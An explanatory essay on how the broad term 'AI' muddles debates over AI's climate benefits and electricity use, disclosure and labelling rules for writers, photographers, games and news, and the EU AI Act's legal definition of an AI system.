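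Google's solar mapping tool, which uses image recognition to assess roofs for solar panels, probably does help reduce emissions. Google said it had helped partners avoid 6 million tonnes of emissions in 2024, about 6,000 times the 1,000 tonnes that came from running it. Joshi found in the footnotes that the 6 million tonnes covered everything the panels had avoided, including panels that people would have installed anyway. But even if the tool was responsible for only 1% of the saving, that would be 60,000 tonnes, or 60 times what it emitted. A specialised model can therefore be good for the climate even if its claimed benefit is greatly overstated.

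The campaigners exaggerated too. Climate Action Against Disinformation's *Big Tech's AI Climate Hoax* called 74% of the claims "unproven", but that figure is just the share that didn't cite a published paper. A claim can be true without a citation, and the solar example suggests that at least some of these are.

### What the companies and the IEA say

Google told a reporter that its estimates rest on "a robust substantiation process grounded in the best available science". Microsoft declined to comment and the IEA did not respond, according to *Claims that AI can help fix climate dismissed as greenwashing*, an article on e-mc2.gr. The same article reports that the IEA's claims were better supported than the two companies' claims. Roughly a third of the IEA's claims cited academic publications, while most of the companies' claims had no evidence.

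When the IEA presented *Energy and AI* in 2025, it said that the potential savings from widespread use of AI in the energy sector "far outweigh" the direct emissions from powering AI, if governments and companies created the right conditions. Its 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules of energy by 2035. That is about 3,600 terawatt-hours (TWh), nearly four times the electricity that the agency expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030.

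The IEA may well be right that the potential savings outweigh the data centres' electricity use. But the data centres are using that electricity now, while the savings depend on energy companies adopting the tools. The agency's survey of those companies found that the biggest obstacle was a lack of digital skills. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* presents this gap between electricity use and adoption as the main news in the update.

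Joshi notes that the reviewers of the 2025 report included staff of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia. Staff of some of these companies also reviewed the update, Spencer and Singh's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, but so did Sasha Luccioni, who has pressed the industry to disclose its carbon footprint.

### Where the meaning changes

Google made the case for AI most fully in April 2026. In *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (2026), Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues write that, with responsible development, AI's environmental benefits "will vastly outweigh its costs". They add that realising the benefits requires investment in data centres. People often combine claims like these into an argument for the current building boom:

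1. AI reduces emissions. (Here "AI" means specialised models, such as the solar tool.)
2. AI needs many large new data centres. (The meaning changes here, because most of the new demand comes from generative AI.)
3. The emissions that AI prevents will exceed the emissions from its data centres. (Now "AI" means both kinds together.)
4. Therefore, building the new data centres is good for the climate.

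The conclusion wouldn't follow even if the first three steps were true. Suppose specialised models cause 1 unit of emissions and prevent 20, while chatbots cause 10 and prevent none. AI as a whole prevents 9 more units than it causes, so step 3 holds, but without the chatbots the difference would be 19. The ten-to-one ratio is invented, but it falls within the range Joshi takes from Schneider Electric, whose 2030 scenarios have generative AI using six to fourteen times as much energy as traditional AI.

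David Rolnick, who co-founded the non-profit Climate Change AI and led a 2019 survey of climate uses for machine learning, complained about this sales pitch on social media. "We can have the former without the latter", he wrote, meaning that we can have the AI that helps the climate without the AI that uses a lot of energy.

Defending the conclusion requires another premise. One possibility is that chatbots themselves reduce emissions, but Joshi found almost no evidence of this in the documents he examined. Another is that the specialised tools depend on the chatbot business, which pays for the chips and the researchers. This argument is reasonable, but the word "AI" alone does not support it. Rolnick's survey counts against a strong version, since it listed many such uses three years before ChatGPT. A weaker version, that the money helps specialised models improve faster, could easily be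 true.

### How much electricity AI uses

Data centres used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, or 1.5% of the world's total. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) uses IEA figures to divide this into about 155 TWh for data centres dedicated to AI and 330 TWh for all others, which handle services such as email, video streaming and online banking. AI's share is therefore about a third of data-centre electricity and 0.5% of the world's electricity.

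Other estimates differ. S&P Global's figure for 2025 is higher, at about 788 TWh, partly because it includes cryptocurrency mining. *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (IANS, 2026) reports a forecast of 565 TWh in 2026, up from 447 TWh in 2025.

AI's share of data-centre electricity use is rising quickly. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centres. In the IEA's main projection for 2030, AI-focused centres use about 465 TWh and other data centres 480 TWh. AI-focused centres would account for about two-thirds of the growth from 2025 and about half of the 2030 total.

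The estimates for a single request vary even more, depending on what someone asks the software to do:

| Request | Estimated electricity |
|---|---|
| Typical text question to Gemini (Google's median) | 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) |
| Average ChatGPT query (OpenAI's chief executive) | 0.34 Wh |
| Question with 7,500 words of input | 2.5 Wh |
| Question with 75,000 words of input | 40 Wh |
| Task for an agent that reasons at length | about 50 Wh, counting only the main chips |

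The first two figures date from 2025. The IEA says that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen by a factor of at least ten each year, so a simple question probably uses less now. Many people still remember an older estimate, which Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* gives as 2.9 Wh in 2024, nearly ten times the 0.3 Wh of a conventional Google search. By the newer estimates, a typical chatbot question uses about as much energy as that search.

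The agent at the bottom of the table uses over a hundred times as much electricity as the typical question. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, doubles the 50 Wh to allow for cooling and other equipment, and calculates that 24 such tasks a day would use 2,400 Wh. That is about as much as one tumble dryer load, or 7% of the average American's daily electricity. A hundred ordinary questions would use about 30 Wh, which the average American uses in just over a minute. Chatbots and agents therefore differ greatly in electricity use, even though both run on LLMs and the same company may sell them in the same app.

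### The same mistake in reverse

People who dislike chatbots can make the opposite mistake by attributing other services' electricity use to them. Ritchie imagines 10 billion text queries a day, about four times the number reported for ChatGPT, and assumes that each uses 1 Wh, a high estimate. Together they would use 3.65 TWh a year. Dividing the electricity used by all data centres, which also stream films and process bank transfers, by the same number of queries would give 133 Wh per query, over 400 times the usual estimate.

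The 3.65 TWh is only about 2% of the 155 TWh used by AI-focused data centres, so even these are mostly doing something else. Ritchie calls the rest a puzzle, because companies don't publish what their servers are doing. Training doesn't seem to explain it: by one estimate, training Grok 4, a large model from 2025, took 0.31 TWh. Agents alone are an unlikely explanation too, because at 100 Wh per task they would have had to do about four billion tasks a day. Ritchie thinks the most plausible answer is AI used across the internet, including in search summaries, social media feeds, advertising, content moderation and translation. Search summaries can't be a large part of this if they use about as much energy as simple questions, because the IEA calculates that answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI query would take less than 4 TWh a year.

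This also matters for Joshi's argument. If the software that ranks social media posts and chooses adverts uses much of the electricity, then some of the heaviest users are specialised models, and the contrast between clean "traditional" AI and dirty generative AI would be too simple. Nobody outside the companies can currently settle this, and Schneider Electric's scenarios don't settle it because they are projections.

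The figure for a single question is less reassuring if, as Joshi suspects in *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact*, much generated text appears without anyone clearly wanting it, as when a search engine puts a paragraph above the results. Even people who avoid chatbots set off some of this computing, so those who count only their own questions will underestimate their share.

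The other form of the mistake is to criticise a different kind of software for the energy that chatbots use. Google DeepMind's hurricane model, for example, is a specialised model trained on records of past weather. The news agency AFP reported in November 2026 that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and that the US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools. That gives people about an extra day of equally reliable warning.

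It is reasonable to say that AI uses an alarming amount of electricity and that the hurricane model is AI. But it doesn't follow that forecasters should give up the model, because the first claim is about the whole industry and the second is about one program. Google's solar tool gives some idea of the difference in scale. Running it caused about 1,000 tonnes of emissions in 2024, while one estimate that Joshi cites puts all AI systems at between 32.6 and 79.7 million tonnes in 2025. Removing a tool of that size would reduce the total by less than one part in thirty thousand.

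The hurricane model helps people cope with dangerous weather but doesn't cut emissions, so a company can't set it against the emissions of its data centres. Joshi counted 18 claims about adapting to climate change separately for this reason, and none of them involved a general-purpose chatbot.

### When it is fair to treat AI as one thing

The broad word "AI" is sometimes the right one. An electricity grid has to supply a data centre whatever its servers are doing, and chatbots, translation services and image recognition can share the same kinds of chips. Data centres use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity and more than a quarter of Virginia's. A resident who objects to a new one, or to a gas power station built to supply it, doesn't need to know which models will run there. For a planning decision, "data centre" is an even better term than "AI", because it also covers servers used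 for email and streaming films.

According to the IEA, the largest technology companies' capital spending passed $400 billion in 2025, and the agency expected it to rise by 75% in 2026. Five companies now spend more than the whole world invests in oil and gas production. Shareholders and lenders are paying for capacity that a company can later use for a chatbot, an advertising system or a weather model. A critic who thinks this money would do more good in clean energy is objecting to the industry as a whole, so pointing to one useful model isn't much of an answer.

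Companies also encourage people to lump different kinds of AI together when they report their own emissions. Google, Microsoft and Meta have each named AI as a reason for their growing use of energy and resources, but none has published how much of the growth comes from AI. Joshi points out that Google has estimated the energy used by a single Gemini question, so it could presumably estimate a company-wide total. Green Matters' *Google and Microsoft claim their AI models can benefit climate* quotes his suggestion for companies that think people exaggerate the impact of generative AI. They could simply say that their electricity use grew by, for example, six terawatt-hours this year and that two of those were for generative AI.

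## Writers and photographers: which tools count as using AI

Anyone who makes a rule about using AI has to decide which tools it covers. In 2024 an American writing organisation and Meta, the owner of Instagram, both got into trouble over this. The writing organisation declined to take a position on AI because the category was so large. Meta put the same label on pictures from an image generator and on photographs with a speck of dust removed.

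### NaNoWriMo's statement

National Novel Writing Month, or NaNoWriMo, challenged people every November to write 50,000 words of a novel. At the end of August 2024, the non-profit that ran it said it would neither support nor condemn any approach to writing, including the use of AI. It also said it believed that "the categorical condemnation of Artificial Intelligence has classist and ableist undertones", as 404 Media's *NaNoWriMo Says Condemning AI Is ‘Classist and Ableist’* reported.

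NaNoWriMo argued that some writers can't afford to pay people for help at certain stages, and that some need more support because of their abilities or education, according to The Decoder's *NaNoWriMo faces backlash after suggesting anti-AI attitudes are classist and ableist*. These are good reasons for letting people use a grammar checker or dictation software. *NaNoWriMo* (2024), a post on the forum MetaFilter, offers the charitable reading that the organisation was defending tools like Grammarly. The post also mentions that the new sponsor that year was ProWritingAid, an editing program that had added AI functions.

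Most of the writers who objected to NaNoWriMo's defence of writing with AI meant something else by "AI". Dataconomy's *AI usage controversy around NaNoWriMo heats up* (2024) quotes the novelist Chuck Wendig, who wrote that "Generative AI empowers not the artist, not the writer, but the tech industry", and that it steals existing work. The novelist Daniel José Older resigned from NaNoWriMo's Writers Board and urged every writer he knew to do the same. A third author resigned in a newsletter post, Scribendi's *No More NaNoWriMo* (2024), and excluded from the criticism software that helps medical researchers analyse huge datasets. Many disabled writers objected too. One commenter quoted in Literary Hub's *NaNoWriMo defends writing with AI and pisses off the whole internet* suspected that the organisation was using the words "classist" and "ableist" to shut down criticism of its partnership with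 an AI company.

Within days NaNoWriMo added a paragraph, which appears in File 770's *Pixel Scroll 9/2/24 Fifth Scrollboard Outside Pixel, California* (2024). In it, NaNoWriMo acknowledged that "bad actors" were harming writers. It described AI as "a large umbrella technology" that includes both generative and non-generative kinds, and concluded that it was "simply too big to categorically endorse or not endorse".

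NaNoWriMo was right that AI is too broad a category to judge as a whole. Condemning all of it would mean condemning the grammar checker in most participants' word processors and the dictation software that some disabled writers depend on. The obvious next step was to divide the category, and the new paragraph already contained the words for doing so. Participants were asking the fairly narrow question of whether somebody could have a chatbot write the novel and still claim the 50,000 words. NaNoWriMo had earlier given a better answer on its site, welcoming AI as an aid but telling people that having ChatGPT write the entire novel would defeat the purpose.

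The organisation also applied its point inconsistently. If "AI" covers too much to condemn as a whole, then "condemning AI is ableist" is too broad as well. The charge is fair against someone who wants to ban dictation software, but hardly any of the critics wanted that.

NaNoWriMo had decent reasons to stay neutral, even about chatbots. It didn't check how people wrote their words, and someone who cheated took nothing from anyone else. One can also reasonably argue that a dyslexic writer, or one who can't afford an editor, should be free to have an LLM tidy their sentences. Neither argument depends on how many other things people call AI.

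NaNoWriMo announced at the end of March 2025 that it was closing, and blamed its finances. Ad Astra, a science-fiction writing organisation that started its own November event in response to the dispute, titled its account "How AI Killed NaNoWriMo". AI was probably not the only cause, because NaNoWriMo had already lost a lot of goodwill over its handling of child-safety complaints.

### A label for retouched photographs

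Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began putting the label "Made with AI" on pictures, video and audio in May 2024. Photographers soon found it on their own work. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found it on his picture of a basketball game. Photographer Noah Kalina wrote that if the term covered retouched photos, it had no meaning.

Meta's software usually labelled a picture because of a note in the image file, not because of how the picture looked. Editing programs can write this note, in an industry-standard format, to record that someone used a generative tool, and Meta's systems read it when a user uploads the file. Meta explains on its help pages that a program may leave such a note even if it uses AI only to change a picture's size or colour.

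The photography site PetaPixel tested this with a photograph that had a small speck on it. Instagram added the label when the tester removed the speck with Photoshop's Generative Fill, which paints in new pixels from an image generator. Photoshop's older tools, which remove specks by copying or blending nearby pixels, didn't trigger the label, though the result looks much the same. Pasting the edited picture into a new file removed both the note and the label. So a photographer who cleaned up a real scene could get the label, while someone posting an entirely artificial picture could avoid it by using a generator that wrote no note.

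Meta also put the same "Made with AI" label on pictures created with generative AI and pictures edited with it, although the industry's vocabulary has separate codes for the two. In its own account, Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, Meta acknowledges that even minor AI edits were getting the label, which surprised many creators.

In July 2024 Meta changed the wording to "AI info". People could click on it for an explanation, but according to Digital Camera World's *Meta updates its "Made with AI" labels after backlash*, the first thing they saw was still "made with AI". The new label is accurate for every picture that carries it, but viewers learn almost nothing from it. Data Phoenix's *Meta is relocating the AI info label in AI-edited or modified images* describes a more useful later change, in which Meta moved the label from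 the post to a menu if people had only edited the content with AI.

That finally applied the distinction between creating and editing, but the distinction doesn't quite meet viewers' needs, since removing a speck of dust is as much an edit as removing a person from a crowd. The later system put both disclosures in the menu.

### What readers think "AI-generated" means

Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how people interpret a label like this in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024). In two experiments, 4,976 people in the United States and Britain judged how accurate news headlines were and how willing they would be to share them. People and AI had each written some of the true headlines and some of the false ones. Different groups saw the headlines with no label, with the label "AI-generated" or, in the first experiment, with the label "False".

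Labeling a headline "AI-generated" made people rate it as less accurate and less willing to share it, even when it was true or written by a person. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling it "False".

In the second experiment, Altay and Gilardi looked for the reason by giving some groups a definition of "AI-generated". In the weakest definition, AI had only improved the clarity and style of the text, while in the strongest it had chosen the topic and written the whole article. People who saw the label without a definition reacted much like those who got the strongest one, and the weaker definitions largely removed the effect. So without a definition, readers seem to assume that AI did everything. Photographers feared that people would read "Made with AI" the same way, although the experiment used headlines, not pictures.

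Readers' comfort with news also depends on how much of the work AI does. The Reuters Institute, which studies journalism, found that 62% of people were comfortable with news made entirely by humans, 21% with news made by AI with human oversight, and 12% with news made entirely by AI, according to *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026). The institute's figure for news made mostly by a journalist with some help from AI was 43%. A label that doesn't distinguish between the three kinds of news made with AI leaves out a difference that readers care about.

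Later research suggests that explaining exactly what the AI did may not be enough to prevent distrust. *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports 13 experiments in which people judged professors, managers, designers and others who either disclosed using AI or did not. People consistently had less trust in those who disclosed it, and rewording the disclosure did not solve the problem. They reacted even worse when somebody else exposed the use of AI, so there is still a reason to disclose it.

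These results only partly conflict with Altay and Gilardi's. A reader judging a headline wants to know whether it is true, and that has little to do with whether a machine polished the wording. Someone judging a professor wants to know whether the professor did the job properly, and Schilke and Reimann's explanation is that people regard using AI as less legitimate. A more precise disclosure may therefore help readers judge a headline but do little for the professor.

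*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested how the amount of detail in an AI disclosure affects trust, using news articles with no disclosure, a single line or a full explanation. Trust fell only with the full explanation, though about two-thirds of the participants said they preferred it. The study had just 40 participants, so the finding is tentative.

If people are trusted less when they disclose using AI, it matters a great deal which tools a disclosure rule covers. Someone who has to declare a grammar checker loses some of the same trust as someone who had a chatbot write the whole piece.

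### Scripts, journals, encyclopedias and games

Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won a contract that separates generative AI from "traditional AI". It defines generative AI as a kind that "learns patterns from data and produces content". Traditional AI includes technologies used for visual effects and for operational or analytical work, according to *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023).

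Read literally, the definition of generative AI also covers a neural grammar checker, which learns patterns from data and produces written material. This causes less trouble than one might expect, because the most important clause applies whether or not a tool counts as generative. According to the guild's *Know Your Rights* page, neither kind of AI counts as a writer, so nothing that either produces can be "literary material", which is what writers get paid and credited for. If a studio generates a screenplay with a chatbot and hires someone to fix it, the contract requires the studio to treat that person as the screenplay's first writer. Without the clause, the studio could offer the lower fee for a rewrite.

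Writers may use AI if the company agrees, but the company can't require them to, and it must tell them when material it gives them is AI-generated. The 2026 renewal, which runs until May 2030, keeps these terms and gives the Writers Guild of America (WGA) a right to written notice when a company licenses scripts to train a commercial generative system.

The guild's advice also goes beyond generative AI. It tells writers to refuse when a company asks to have AI transcribe a pitch meeting. Transcription software gives the company a written version of the writer's ideas that nobody has paid for, even though it doesn't invent a story.

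Scholarly publishers worried mostly about who is responsible for a text. They agree that a chatbot can't be an author and that ordinary spelling checks need no declaration, but they differ on which other uses authors must declare. Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, exempts "AI assisted copy editing", meaning improvements to a human-written text's readability, grammar and tone. Elsevier's policy, introduced in 2023, exempted only basic tools for checking things like grammar and spelling, and required authors to declare any generative AI they used to improve their language. An author who had a chatbot smooth a paragraph would therefore have had to declare it to Elsevier but not to Springer Nature.

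English Wikipedia has a stricter rule. In March 2026 its editors prohibited the use of LLMs to write or rewrite articles, on the grounds that the results often break the site's core policies, such as the one requiring that readers can check every claim against a source. Editors may still ask an LLM for basic corrections to their own writing and accept them after checking, as long as it adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate articles from other language editions, subject to further checks. The editors also warned that an LLM may change the meaning when asked only for corrections, as Claude Haiku did with the student essay about self-driving cars.

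On Steam, the largest shop for PC games, Valve has asked developers since January 2024 to disclose AI-generated content. Its form separates content made in advance from content that a game generates while someone is playing. Valve rewrote the form two years later because programming tools with AI in them had become common. It now asks about material that players will see or hear, including artwork, sound, story and translation, but not about tools that only make developers more efficient.

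Tim Sweeney, whose company Epic Games runs a rival shop, argued in November 2025 that AI labels make no sense for games because nearly all of them will soon involve AI. Valve's revision partly addresses this objection by limiting the question to what reaches the player.

Even a rule limited to generative AI can be hard to apply. In December 2025 the Indie Game Awards withdrew two prizes from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* because its developers had used generative AI for some placeholder images. A few had ended up in the released game, and the studio had replaced them within days. The organisers' rule excluded any use of generative AI in development, so the game was ineligible even though the images were temporary.

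### A student and her grammar checker

Students face the same uncertainty, and they can be punished for guessing wrong. In late 2023 Marley Stevens, a student at the University of North Georgia, received a zero for an essay after the detection software Turnitin flagged it as AI-generated. She said she had used only the free version of Grammarly, to fix spelling and punctuation, and that the university's website had recommended it. The university put her on academic probation, and she said she lost her scholarship as a result. The university wouldn't discuss her case.

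Nobody outside the university can say for certain what she did. "Did you use AI?" would have been a bad question to ask her, because Grammarly advertised itself as an AI writing assistant, and an honest student who had only corrected her commas would have had to answer yes. Grammarly also offered generative features by then, so naming the tool wouldn't have settled the matter either. Turnitin has said that ordinary Grammarly corrections don't usually set off its detector, but text from the generative features may.

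Some teachers now set rules by task instead of by tool. The AI Assessment Scale, which Mike Perkins, Leon Furze and colleagues proposed, originally had five levels, from no AI to unrestricted use. At the middle level, students could use AI to make their own work clearer but not to create new content, and they had to attach the version they wrote without it. Comparing the two versions gives a teacher better evidence than a detector's score, provided the student didn't generate the "original" as well.

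### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The most ambitious attempt to draw a line between tools that count as using AI and tools that don't is in European law. Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers of generative systems to put a machine-readable mark on the text, images, audio and video their systems produce, so that software can detect where the material came from. The mark need not be visible to readers. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to comply, and the maximum fine is €15 million or, for larger companies, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is more.

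The rule doesn't apply where a system only assists with "standard editing" or doesn't substantially alter what the user put in. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt spellchecking, grammar correction, minor polishing and the removal of dust spots or red-eye from a photograph, so the speck removal that triggered Instagram's label would be exempt. Under them, summaries need a mark, and so does a rewrite that changes a text's style, structure and meaning.

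In the draft it published for consultation in May 2026, the European Commission listed translations, blurred faces and colourised black-and-white pictures as examples of changes that had to be marked. By July all three were on the exempt list. There are arguments both ways. A translation, for example, aims to keep the meaning, but every word in it is new, and a mistranslated quotation can mislead people badly.

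The rules for games and for Wikipedia treat translation differently again:

| Rule | Correcting grammar | Translating | Writing new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | Allowed on an editor's own writing, after checking | Allowed from other Wikipedias, after checking | Banned |
| Steam's form | Not mentioned | Developer must disclose it | Developer must disclose it |
| Article 50 marking rule | Exempt | Exempt | Provider must mark it |

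These differences mostly make sense because the rules have different purposes. Wikipedia's editors want articles to match their sources, and a person who reads both languages can check whether a translation does. People who buy games may care whether a human translator got the work. The EU's rule is meant to prevent deception, and an accurate translation of a real document doesn't deceive anyone about its content.

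The marking rule's main weakness is that it applies to each piece of output rather than each product. The same chatbot may correct a paragraph's commas in one reply and rewrite it in the next. The Commission exempts only replies that make minor changes, so the provider would have to identify them automatically. The user's request is a poor guide, because in van Nuenen's experiment models changed the style of personal stories even when asked to preserve the author's voice. A cautious provider might mark everything, including lightly corrected text, and anyone who then treated the mark as proof of AI authorship would repeat Meta's mistake.

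Under a separate rule in Article 50, anyone who professionally publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must label it visibly, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Commission interprets "reviewed" to mean that the person checked the facts, and correcting the spelling doesn't count. The exception depends on what a person did after the text was generated, so nobody has to measure how much a machine changed. A newspaper can therefore print an AI-written article without a label if an editor has checked it properly.

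The rule serves readers who want someone to be answerable for mistakes, but it will not satisfy those who want to know whether a machine wrote the article. In June the Commission published a voluntary code of practice, drawn up by independent experts, on how providers should mark material and how publishers should label it. According to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*, the code has now been formally recognised as adequate, so companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply.

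## The European Union's legal definition of an AI system

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, including the marking rule in Article 50, apply only to "AI systems". The Act needs a single definition of that term, rather than the several a textbook might offer, because companies that sell software have to know whether they could be fined. The EU's institutions spent almost three years agreeing on one.

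### From a list of techniques to one verb

In April 2021, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed defining an AI system as software that developers had built with at least one technique from an attached list, and that could generate outputs such as predictions or decisions for goals that people had set. The list's three groups were machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches (such as the expert systems of the 1980s), and "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods".

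Developers could have checked their software against the list, and the Commission could have updated it as techniques changed. The third group was a problem because a spreadsheet that fits a straight line through last year's sales and extends it to next month uses a statistical approach and makes a prediction, so it would have been an AI system.

The member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, dropped the third group in December 2022 because they wanted clearer criteria for telling AI from simpler software. The European Parliament dropped the whole list in June 2023 and moved closer to the definition that the OECD had used since 2019. In November 2023, while the Council and Parliament were still negotiating, the OECD revised its definition, and they adopted most of the revision word for word.

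| Version | Techniques named | Objectives | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Machine learning; logic and knowledge; statistics, search and optimisation | "human-defined" | "generate outputs" |
| Council, December 2022 | Machine learning; logic and knowledge | "a given set" | "infers how to achieve" the objectives |
| Parliament, June 2023 | None | "explicit or implicit" | "generate outputs" |
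| OECD, November 2023 | None | "explicit or implicit" | "infers" how to generate outputs |
| Article 3(1), 2024 | None | "explicit or implicit" | "infers" how to generate outputs |

Dropping "human-defined" from the definition made sense because a company could otherwise have argued that an LLM has no human-defined objectives, since it learns from its training text to do many things that nobody wrote down as a goal. The OECD's 2019 definition still included the phrase, and a 2020 US statute copied that definition almost exactly.

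Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed more than 80 legal, technical and policy documents and found that most of the definitions in laws and standards derive from the OECD's. This common source helps companies that sell in several countries, but it also spreads any vagueness in the OECD's wording. Sun and colleagues think the OECD's revisions made some of that vagueness worse.

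Part of the list of techniques survives in Recital 12, an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble. It names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, the two groups that the member states had kept, as the techniques that allow a system to infer. Recital 12 also excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", meaning rules that people wrote and a computer carries out.

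### Seven elements, and the one that matters

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, published in February 2025 and formally adopted that July, split the definition in Article 3(1) of the AI Act into seven elements. An AI system (1) is machine-based, (2) operates with some autonomy, (3) may adapt after release, (4) has explicit or implicit objectives, (5) infers from its input how to generate outputs, (6) produces outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and (7) can influence a physical or virtual environment through those outputs. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the definition means.

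Most of these elements exclude almost no software. All software runs on a machine, and adaptation is optional because the definition says only that a system "may" adapt. The Commission counts a system as autonomous if it produces an output by itself from what a person typed in, provided that nobody specified that exact output, so a pocket calculator arguably qualifies. Nearly every useful program also has an objective and produces something that affects at least a document or a screen.

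The remaining term in the definition is "infers". In everyday English, to infer is to draw a conclusion, which almost any program could be said to do. The Commission reads the phrase "infers how to generate outputs" as mainly about how developers built the system. A machine-learning system's method of turning input into output comes from training data, while a knowledge-based system's method comes from applying logic to facts and rules that experts supplied.

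Here are the seven elements applied to a spellchecker that uses only a word list, such as the Stanford laboratory's SPELL, to a dedicated neural translator and to a chatbot:

| Element | Dictionary spellchecker | Neural translator | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Machine-based | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Some autonomy | Yes, it finds its own suggestions | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Adapts after release (optional) | Only by storing new words | Usually not | Usually not |
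| 4. Objectives | Explicit: find words not on the list | Explicit: match human translations in training | Explicit and implicit |
| 5. Infers | Probably not | Yes, by machine learning | Yes, by machine learning |
| 6. Outputs | Recommendations | Content | Content, recommendations, sometimes decisions |
| 7. Can influence an environment | Yes, a document | Yes | Yes |
| **Result** | **Probably not an AI system** | **AI system** | **AI system** |

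The spellchecker meets every element of the definition except the fifth, which it probably fails. The Commission describes knowledge-based systems as ones that can "reason" over encoded knowledge with operations such as sorting, searching and matching. A dictionary is encoded knowledge about English, and SPELL searches it for matches. But databases also look up records that meet a condition, and the Commission puts them outside the definition. SPELL seems closer to a database, since it draws no conclusion about a word beyond whether the word, or a near neighbour, is on the list.

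It is harder to say whether the definition covers *correct*, the spelling corrector of 1990. The program used machine learning, but the Commission also excludes systems whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", and *correct* relied on little more than counting.

### What the Commission leaves out

The European Commission describes four kinds of software that fall outside the definition. Two of these are basic data processing, such as a spreadsheet without AI functions or a dashboard of average sales by region, and simple prediction, such as using last week's average temperature as the forecast for tomorrow. These exclusions are sensible and would have answered much of the criticism of the 2021 list.

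Under "classical heuristics", the European Commission's guidelines exclude a chess program that looks ahead by minimax and scores positions by rules that people wrote. Deep Blue, the best-known AI system of the 1990s, used essentially this method, so it would probably not count as an AI system under European law. Yet the same guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among the AI techniques a few pages earlier.

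The fourth group is systems that improve or speed up established mathematical methods, "such as linear or logistic regression". Logistic regression is a common way to score credit applications. Suppose a bank uses its past loans to derive the formula score = −3 + 0.9 × (number of missed payments). The probability of default is 1 / (1 + *e*^(−score)). Someone with one missed payment scores −2.1, which gives 11%, and someone with two scores −1.2, which gives 23%. If the bank refuses everyone above 20%, the second missed payment is enough for a refusal.

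The 3 and the 0.9 came from data, so this is machine learning by any textbook's definition. It's also very close to a spam filter. The filter that multiplied the odds of spam by 50 when a message contained "lottery" could do the same by adding 3.9 to a logistic-regression score, because *e* to the power of 3.9 is about 50. The Commission gives a spam filter trained on labelled messages as an example of an AI system.

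The exclusion can be read as covering only programs that make such calculations run faster, which leaves the credit score inside the definition, or as covering regression itself. The narrower reading seems to me to fit the Commission's examples better. They include allocating satellite bandwidth and approximating cloud physics inside a conventional weather simulation, and none concerns a decision about a person. But the sentence is badly written, and a bank that wanted to avoid the Act could quote it to argue that its credit scoring is excluded.

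The Commission also suggests that many years of established use is a sign that a system does only basic data processing. This turns the AI effect into a legal test, because a method can fall outside the definition once it is old and familiar, even if it still does the same job on the same people.

### Rules that people wrote

Industry groups such as DigitalEurope, which represents technology companies, objected in 2021 that the Commission's list would catch ordinary software. In January 2025, while the Commission was preparing its guidelines, a civil society coalition that included the network European Digital Rights asked it to keep comparatively simple systems inside the definition. The coalition warned that a company could otherwise escape the Act by turning an AI system into a rule-based one with the same function and risks.

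BOSCO, a Spanish government program, is a good test case. Electricity companies use it to check whether a customer qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on the bill. It compares the application with official records and applies the conditions in the regulations. In 2019 Civio, a foundation that investigates public bodies, reported that BOSCO was refusing people who were entitled to the discount. Civio asked for the source code, the government refused, and the case took years to reach Spain's Supreme Court, which ruled in Civio's favour in September 2025.

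Fixed rules can go wrong in very simple ways. Suppose a law gives a discount to every large family, whatever its income, but the first rule in the program refuses anyone whose tax record is missing. The program will then wrongly refuse every large family without a tax record. It involves no learning, but these families understand the decision no better than if a neural network had made it.

BOSCO probably isn't an AI system under Article 3(1), because people wrote all its rules. The Commission's examples leave some doubt, though. They include early medical expert systems, whose rules people also wrote, and older language software built on grammatical knowledge, which seems to cover SYSTRAN's translators. These systems are supposed to qualify because they reason. An expert system keeps its rules separate from the program that applies them, and that program chains them together, so one rule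 might link a patient's symptoms to a likely disease and the next might recommend a test for that disease. An ordinary program works through its instructions in the order the programmer chose.

But a programmer can write the same conditions in either form and get the same answer for every applicant. If the form decides whether the Act applies, the coalition's warning about companies rewriting their software is fair. The risk is greatest for the scoring and eligibility software used to decide on benefits. It is smaller for complicated systems, since nobody can turn a large neural network into a readable set of rules that does the same job.

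Industry's fear was justified too, at least for the 2021 wording, as the sales spreadsheet shows. Harm alone is also a poor guide to what should count as AI. British courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters on evidence from Horizon, a faulty accounting system, and the case for testing Horizon properly did not depend on calling it "AI". BOSCO's critics needed access to its code and a way to challenge refusals. They eventually got access to the code through a dispute over public information, in which it made no difference whether BOSCO was AI.

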